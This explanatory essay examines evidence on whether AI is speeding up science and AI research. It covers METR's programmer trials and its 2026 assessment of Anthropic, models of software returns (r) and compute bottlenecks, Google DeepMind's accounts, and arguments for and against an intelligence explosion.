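Evidence from scientific papers in general is less encouraging. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) examined papers on arXiv, where researchers post their work. By June 2026, the number of papers had grown fastest in AI. Papers did not seem to contain more theorems, tables or figures than before, and errors in mathematical theorems had not become less common since 2022.

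More papers would not necessarily mean more progress. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in *Could AI slow science?* that the number published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress by other measures did not keep pace. Nelson adds that AI trained on existing research may steer scientists towards small advances. She gives the example of Barbara McClintock's discovery that genes can move within a chromosome, which met with years of disbelief because it contradicted accepted ideas. This danger is greatest where experts have to judge whether an idea is promising. It is smaller in mathematics, where a strange idea can win acceptance immediately if its proof passes a proof checker.

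### Trials with programmers

Programming lies between mathematics and drug development. A computer can run new code at once, but people still have to decide what to build, review the result and fit it into an existing system.

In 2023 Sida Peng and colleagues gave 95 programmers a small, self-contained task, writing a simple web server, and those with an AI assistant took 56 percent less time. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced developers brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, yet afterwards believed that it had made them 20 percent faster. AI reduced the time they spent writing code, but they lost more time writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them.

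METR began a second trial that August with newer tools and published the first results in February 2026. Developers from the original group now took about 18 percent less time with AI, though the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. New participants took about 4 percent less. The true gains were probably larger, because many developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and those are likely the tasks where it helps most. As AI became more useful, it became harder to find people willing to work without it, so METR decided to change the design.

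More recent evidence is less direct. A March 2026 study, summarised in METR's *Notes*, found that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed automatic tests. Checking and correcting such work takes up some of the time that AI saves.

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR analysed a report from Anthropic that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. He argued that coding agents had probably made individual researchers more than twice as productive. His estimate depends on how well extra code makes up for limits on the rest of their work, which the elasticity of substitution measures. If code accounts for a third of a researcher's output and the elasticity is 1, eight times as much code doubles the output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. With an elasticity of 0.5, it raises output by only about 40 percent.

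### Copies and tacit knowledge

AI could also raise output without being more intelligent than people. In Noahpinion, Smith points out that a country can't quickly increase its number of skilled workers, while a company can run more copies of an AI system by building more data centres. In Kording and Marinescu's model, copies that only think meet the same limit as faster thinking, but copies that operate robots raise that limit by increasing the physical input. The gain then depends on how quickly factories can produce robots and how well the robots work.

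Smith's second example is tacit knowledge, skill that workers use but can't write down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. No single employee knows how Zeiss does it, because the method is many small techniques spread across the staff. China's rare-earth refineries likewise built up their techniques over four decades. Smith suggests that American refineries could record their workers and equipment with cameras and sensors, and that AI could combine the data and propose small improvements to test.

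A refinery that is behind its rivals can't record techniques its own workers don't know, so it would have to discover them by experiment. Suppose it needs to try 5,000 small changes, and each takes a day on a production line. One line would need almost 14 years, and ten lines would need 500 days. If AI could pick the 1,000 changes most worth trying, ten lines would finish in 100 days.

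## Does AI speed up the research that improves AI?

AI research differs from other research because its product, better AI, can speed up further research. Good's intelligence explosion and the later part of *AI 2027* both depend on this feedback loop. In November 2026, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. A month earlier, Google had reported no significant speedup in its own research. Neither finding shows whether the loop could continue without more people and chips. That depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find and how much computing power it takes to find them.

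### When would progress feed on itself?

Forecasters often use a number, r, for how many times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles. Software quality means how much useful thinking a company gets from a fixed stock of chips. Doubling it lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, or the same number at twice the speed.

Suppose r is 0.8 and a company has put in 100 units of effort. To double quality, it needs a total of 100 × 2^(1/0.8), or 238 units, which is 138 more. To double it again, it needs a total of 566, or 328 more. The second doubling takes 2.38 times as much work as the first. But if AI does all the research, the improved software also works twice as fast, so the second doubling takes only 1.19 times as long. In general,

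time for one doubling / time for the doubling before = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 29 months | 12 years |
| 1 | the same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 2 months | 3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 8 days | 1.7 years |

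Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, so r = 1 is one precise version of Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Near r = 1, the difference builds up gradually. Even with r at 0.8, ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as good within 12 years. With r at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 55 months, so the formula must fail before then, because algorithms can't become infinitely efficient. Also, r should fall as researchers use up the best improvements.

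### What the formula leaves out

The formula applies to a company whose AI does all the research, and no company has reached that stage. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes that AI cannot yet do so, based on early results from an Epoch AI test called InnovationEval. Epoch AI also gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the models could not yet automate that work either. While people still do some of the steps, the time those steps take limits how much automating the rest can speed up research (Amdahl's law).

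The most important omission is the compute that researchers need for experiments. Suppose research effort is the square root of the product of thinking and experiment compute. If the company's chips stay the same, doubling the thinking raises effort by only 41 percent. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only if r is above 2. With r at 1.2, that factor is 1.26 instead of 0.89.

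Better software could remove some of this obstacle by reducing the compute each experiment needs. Halving it would let the same chips run twice as many experiments. But some methods show their benefit only in very large training runs, and testing them at the largest scale a company's chips allow still takes all of those chips.

A discovery does not improve the AI researchers until the company has trained a model that uses it. If training takes three months, doublings that depend on new models can't shrink to eight days unless the company also shortens its training runs. And when a company runs twice as many copies of a model, some will repeat each other's work, so its research effort may not fully double.

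### Do good ideas run out?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how much intelligence a machine gains by using its existing intelligence to improve itself, which he called the returns on cognitive reinvestment. He compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows if each split atom causes even slightly more than one further split on average and dies out if it causes even slightly less than one.

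Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns was human evolution. Natural selection produced brains three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's within a few million years, and the later increases did not seem to need vastly more selection than the earlier ones. Human abilities grew far more than brain size did. He also thought people would underestimate the returns to better minds if they judged by the history of science, because hiring more scientists only adds more brains of the same kind.

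This evidence is indirect. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky at length, attributed much of the human advantage to culture, which lets people build on what others have learned. Evolution is also a poor guide to what happens when designers use the minds they build to improve their methods, because the brains that evolved did not improve the process of evolution.

Economists have measured returns to research more directly. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad cites this result in his case against the singularity hypothesis. He adds that the slowest-improving part of a system eventually holds back the rest, and that physical limits constrain growth. He argues that predictions of long-lasting, accelerating growth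 need unusually strong evidence.

But ideas can get harder to find even when r is well above 1. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 percent a year while research effort grew by about 7 percent, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 5. If chips had been able to do all the research on their successors, an r that high would have been enough for progress to accelerate. For the American economy as a whole, the estimates by Bloom and colleagues imply an r of only about 0.3, at which each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last. So the finding that ideas get harder to find doesn't settle the question, which depends on how quickly they get harder to find in AI software. Thorstad's points about bottlenecks and physical limits apply at any value of r.

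### Estimates of r for AI software

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson looked at evidence of this kind in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and concluded that such an explosion was a real possibility. A software intelligence explosion is accelerating progress from better algorithms alone, without more or better chips. Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier estimated r at roughly 1.4 for image recognition and 0.8 for the chess engine Stockfish, so returns differ between kinds of software.

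In a follow-up, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 for r and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period.

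The range is wide partly because outsiders don't know how fast research inputs are growing. A common method estimates r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, it doubles about 2.6 times a year. Then r is 1.3 if research inputs double twice a year, and 0.86 if they double three times.

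Methods that help only at large scale can bias the estimate of r upwards, because a company with a fixed stock of chips would not get their full benefit. In Davidson's earlier example, efficiency rose 3.3-fold when measured at the new scale but only 2.5-fold at the old one. Measured in doublings, the gain at the old scale is 24 percent smaller. An r of 1.2 would become about 0.9, which would turn acceleration into slowdown. Davidson still expects the correction to be small, because he thinks companies measure their progress every few months. Compute grows less in that time than in a year, and by the next measurement the new method is part of the baseline. He is guessing about how companies work, and asks them to publish the figures needed to test this.

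### Is compute the bottleneck?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well thinking can replace experiment compute. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between staff and compute, using data they collected on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

They got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the first, research depends on the total amount of experiment compute, and the elasticity is about 2.6, so a company could make up for a shortage of chips with more thinking. In the second, research depends on how many experiments a company can run at the scale of its largest models. As those models grow, each experiment takes more compute, so even a fast-growing stock of chips may support few experiments. The elasticity in this version is close to zero, so extra thinking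 would achieve almost nothing without more chips.

Four companies over ten years are too little data to choose between the two versions. Which one is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Patel and Han describe methods that remove obstacles to very large runs, which suggests that small experiments are not always enough. The data also come from a period when people did nearly all the thinking. AIs doing the research might design more informative experiments or detect failing ones sooner.

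### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on its research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work, which used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

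The public part of the evidence is mostly Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. From October 2025, scores on it rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

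The speedup fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. An unusually slow period before October 2025 would also make the later speedup look larger. Such a period would fit nostalgebraist's view that Anthropic was late to adopt large-scale reinforcement learning and then caught up.

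A late catch-up might produce a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that Anthropic's public models alone could fit this pattern, with the jump at Claude Mythos. But the newest unreleased models continue the steeper trend, and including them raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. This makes a lasting change more likely, although a few models over a few months are too little evidence to rule out a longer catch-up.

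METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI.

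Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes. Brinsa reports that one researcher used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led people to try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says this finding applies to the next year. Outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis and most of the other evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers speed up. METR took no payment for the assessment and kept control of its conclusions, but it acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

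Anthropic's own estimate was only slightly lower. In August it reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of that report put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated that one of its indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

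### Twice the progress may need ten times the speed

If a company's models improve twice as fast, its researchers may be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's figure in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Models improve through more training compute and better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and compute still grows at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. If methods used to contribute twice as much as compute, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it.

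Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, as in the square-root formula for research effort. If experiment compute does not grow any faster, doubling the speed at which methods improve would take four times as much research work, and tripling it would take nine times as much.

Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner. In the r model, doubling the growth rate of software quality requires doubling the growth rate of research effort. Suppose hiring used to double the amount of research work every year. To sustain the faster pace, the work would have to grow fourfold a year, assuming experiments don't limit progress. If hiring still only doubles it, the boost from AI must also double every year. Cotra guesses that after several months of faster progress, the boost is already about tenfold. In informal polls in October,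 Anthropic's staff similarly said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast.

If Cotra is right that making researchers ten times faster only doubles progress, AI research is a clear counterexample to the ambitious speed claim. But Cotra derived the tenfold figure by assuming diminishing returns, so it isn't independent evidence for them.

The polls don't provide much support either. Staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

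Survey answers also depend on what "faster" means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines it strictly. AI gives a company a fourfold acceleration if the company would be equally happy to give up AI and instead have its staff do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. By this definition, an employee who writes code four times as fast but spends the afternoon in meetings has a much smaller gain. In April, Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI gave a fourfold acceleration of this kind.

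The measures differ widely even within one company. Tom's Hardware reports on a recurring Anthropic test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

| What rose at Anthropic | By how much |
|---|---|
| Speed of training code after Mythos Preview's improvements | 52 times |
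| Speed of work, according to staff in October | 12 times |
| Code contributed per engineer | 8 times |
| Yearly gain on the internal ability index | 1.9 times |

These figures measure different things, and the code and speed figures come from different months. But together they fit the pattern Cotra's argument predicts of large gains on single steps and a much smaller gain in overall progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's figure for code "almost certainly" overstates the true gain in productivity.

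### Google's two accounts

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety report on the model of that name, found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, though AI was automating some parts of it with people still involved. The news site Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and investment.

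The company's tone changed the following month. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). By this he meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

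Both accounts can be true, because AI can contribute a great deal to progress even if progress doesn't speed up. Suppose a company's models gain 10 points a year. Ideas have become harder to find, so its researchers would now manage only 7 points without AI, which supplies the other 3. AI is then a major factor, but the models still gain 10 points a year. Google may also have sped up during November, but four releases in five weeks are weak evidence of that, since they were variants of one generation with different trade-offs between speed and depth.

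### Naam's case that the loop is weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argued in September that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong as current data suggest just to sustain itself. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI. But he sees sharply diminishing returns despite the impressive figures, attributes the steady progress to rapidly growing spending, and sees no sign of runaway acceleration. He also suggests that companies may need better AI just to maintain their pace, as in the example of the 10 points.

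In terms of Yudkowsky's chain reaction, a weak loop would add little to the initial gain. If every gain in AI led to a further gain 15 percent as large, about the strength Naam describes, a gain of 10 points would lead to 1.5 more, then about 0.2, and so on, for a total of about 11.8 points. If each gain led to another of the same size, the total would grow without limit.

METR's assessment came out six weeks later and weakens Naam's claim that progress has not accelerated, at least for Anthropic. It weakens his main argument less, because a new tool can double a company's pace once without making it double again. The pace would double only once, by Amdahl's law, if AI did half of the work instantly and people still had to do the rest.

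The same example shows a weakness in Naam's position. While people still do part of the work, the loop may look weak, then become much stronger once AI takes over the last few steps. Estimates based on partly automated research can therefore be too low for a fully automated loop. Naam says he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

### Why the findings differ

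Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Kavukcuoglu spoke about AI's contribution to research, Google's safety report covered the speed of the whole process, METR discussed gains on well-specified tasks, and Naam considered whether the process could sustain itself. AI could contribute to a company's research and speed up the whole process while that process remained far from self-sustaining.

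The choice of baseline also matters. METR compared Anthropic with its own past. Suppose Anthropic used to gain 8 points a year and now gains 16, while Google gained 15 in both years. Anthropic would have doubled its pace but would be improving only slightly faster than Google. The public scores are compatible with something like this. Mantell and Stewart report that Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on the ECI in October, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and that Google was closer to the leading models than at any time since February.

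Anthropic may also have handed over more of its research to AI than the other companies did, or had stronger internal models to do it with. The evidence comes from different dates, too. Naam wrote in September, before METR could include Anthropic's October data, and Kavukcuoglu spoke after three more Gemini releases. If the effect of AI on research is growing quickly, an undetectable speedup could become clear within a few months.

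Most of these measurements also favour tasks with answers that a computer can check. Choosing which experiment to run is harder to grade than writing the code for it, so a benchmark index may rise quickly even if AI gets better at choosing experiments only slowly. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

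The next year of data should help show whether AI gave Anthropic a one-time boost or whether the gains compound, as Cotra fears. After a one-time boost, Anthropic's index should keep rising at about the new rate or slow down. If the gains compound, the rate should increase again even if compute grows no faster than before. The clearest test would use the figures Davidson asks companies to publish, which compare new methods with old ones at the same training compute. With those figures and records of staff time, AI use and experiment compute, researchers could estimate r without inferring it from benchmark scores.
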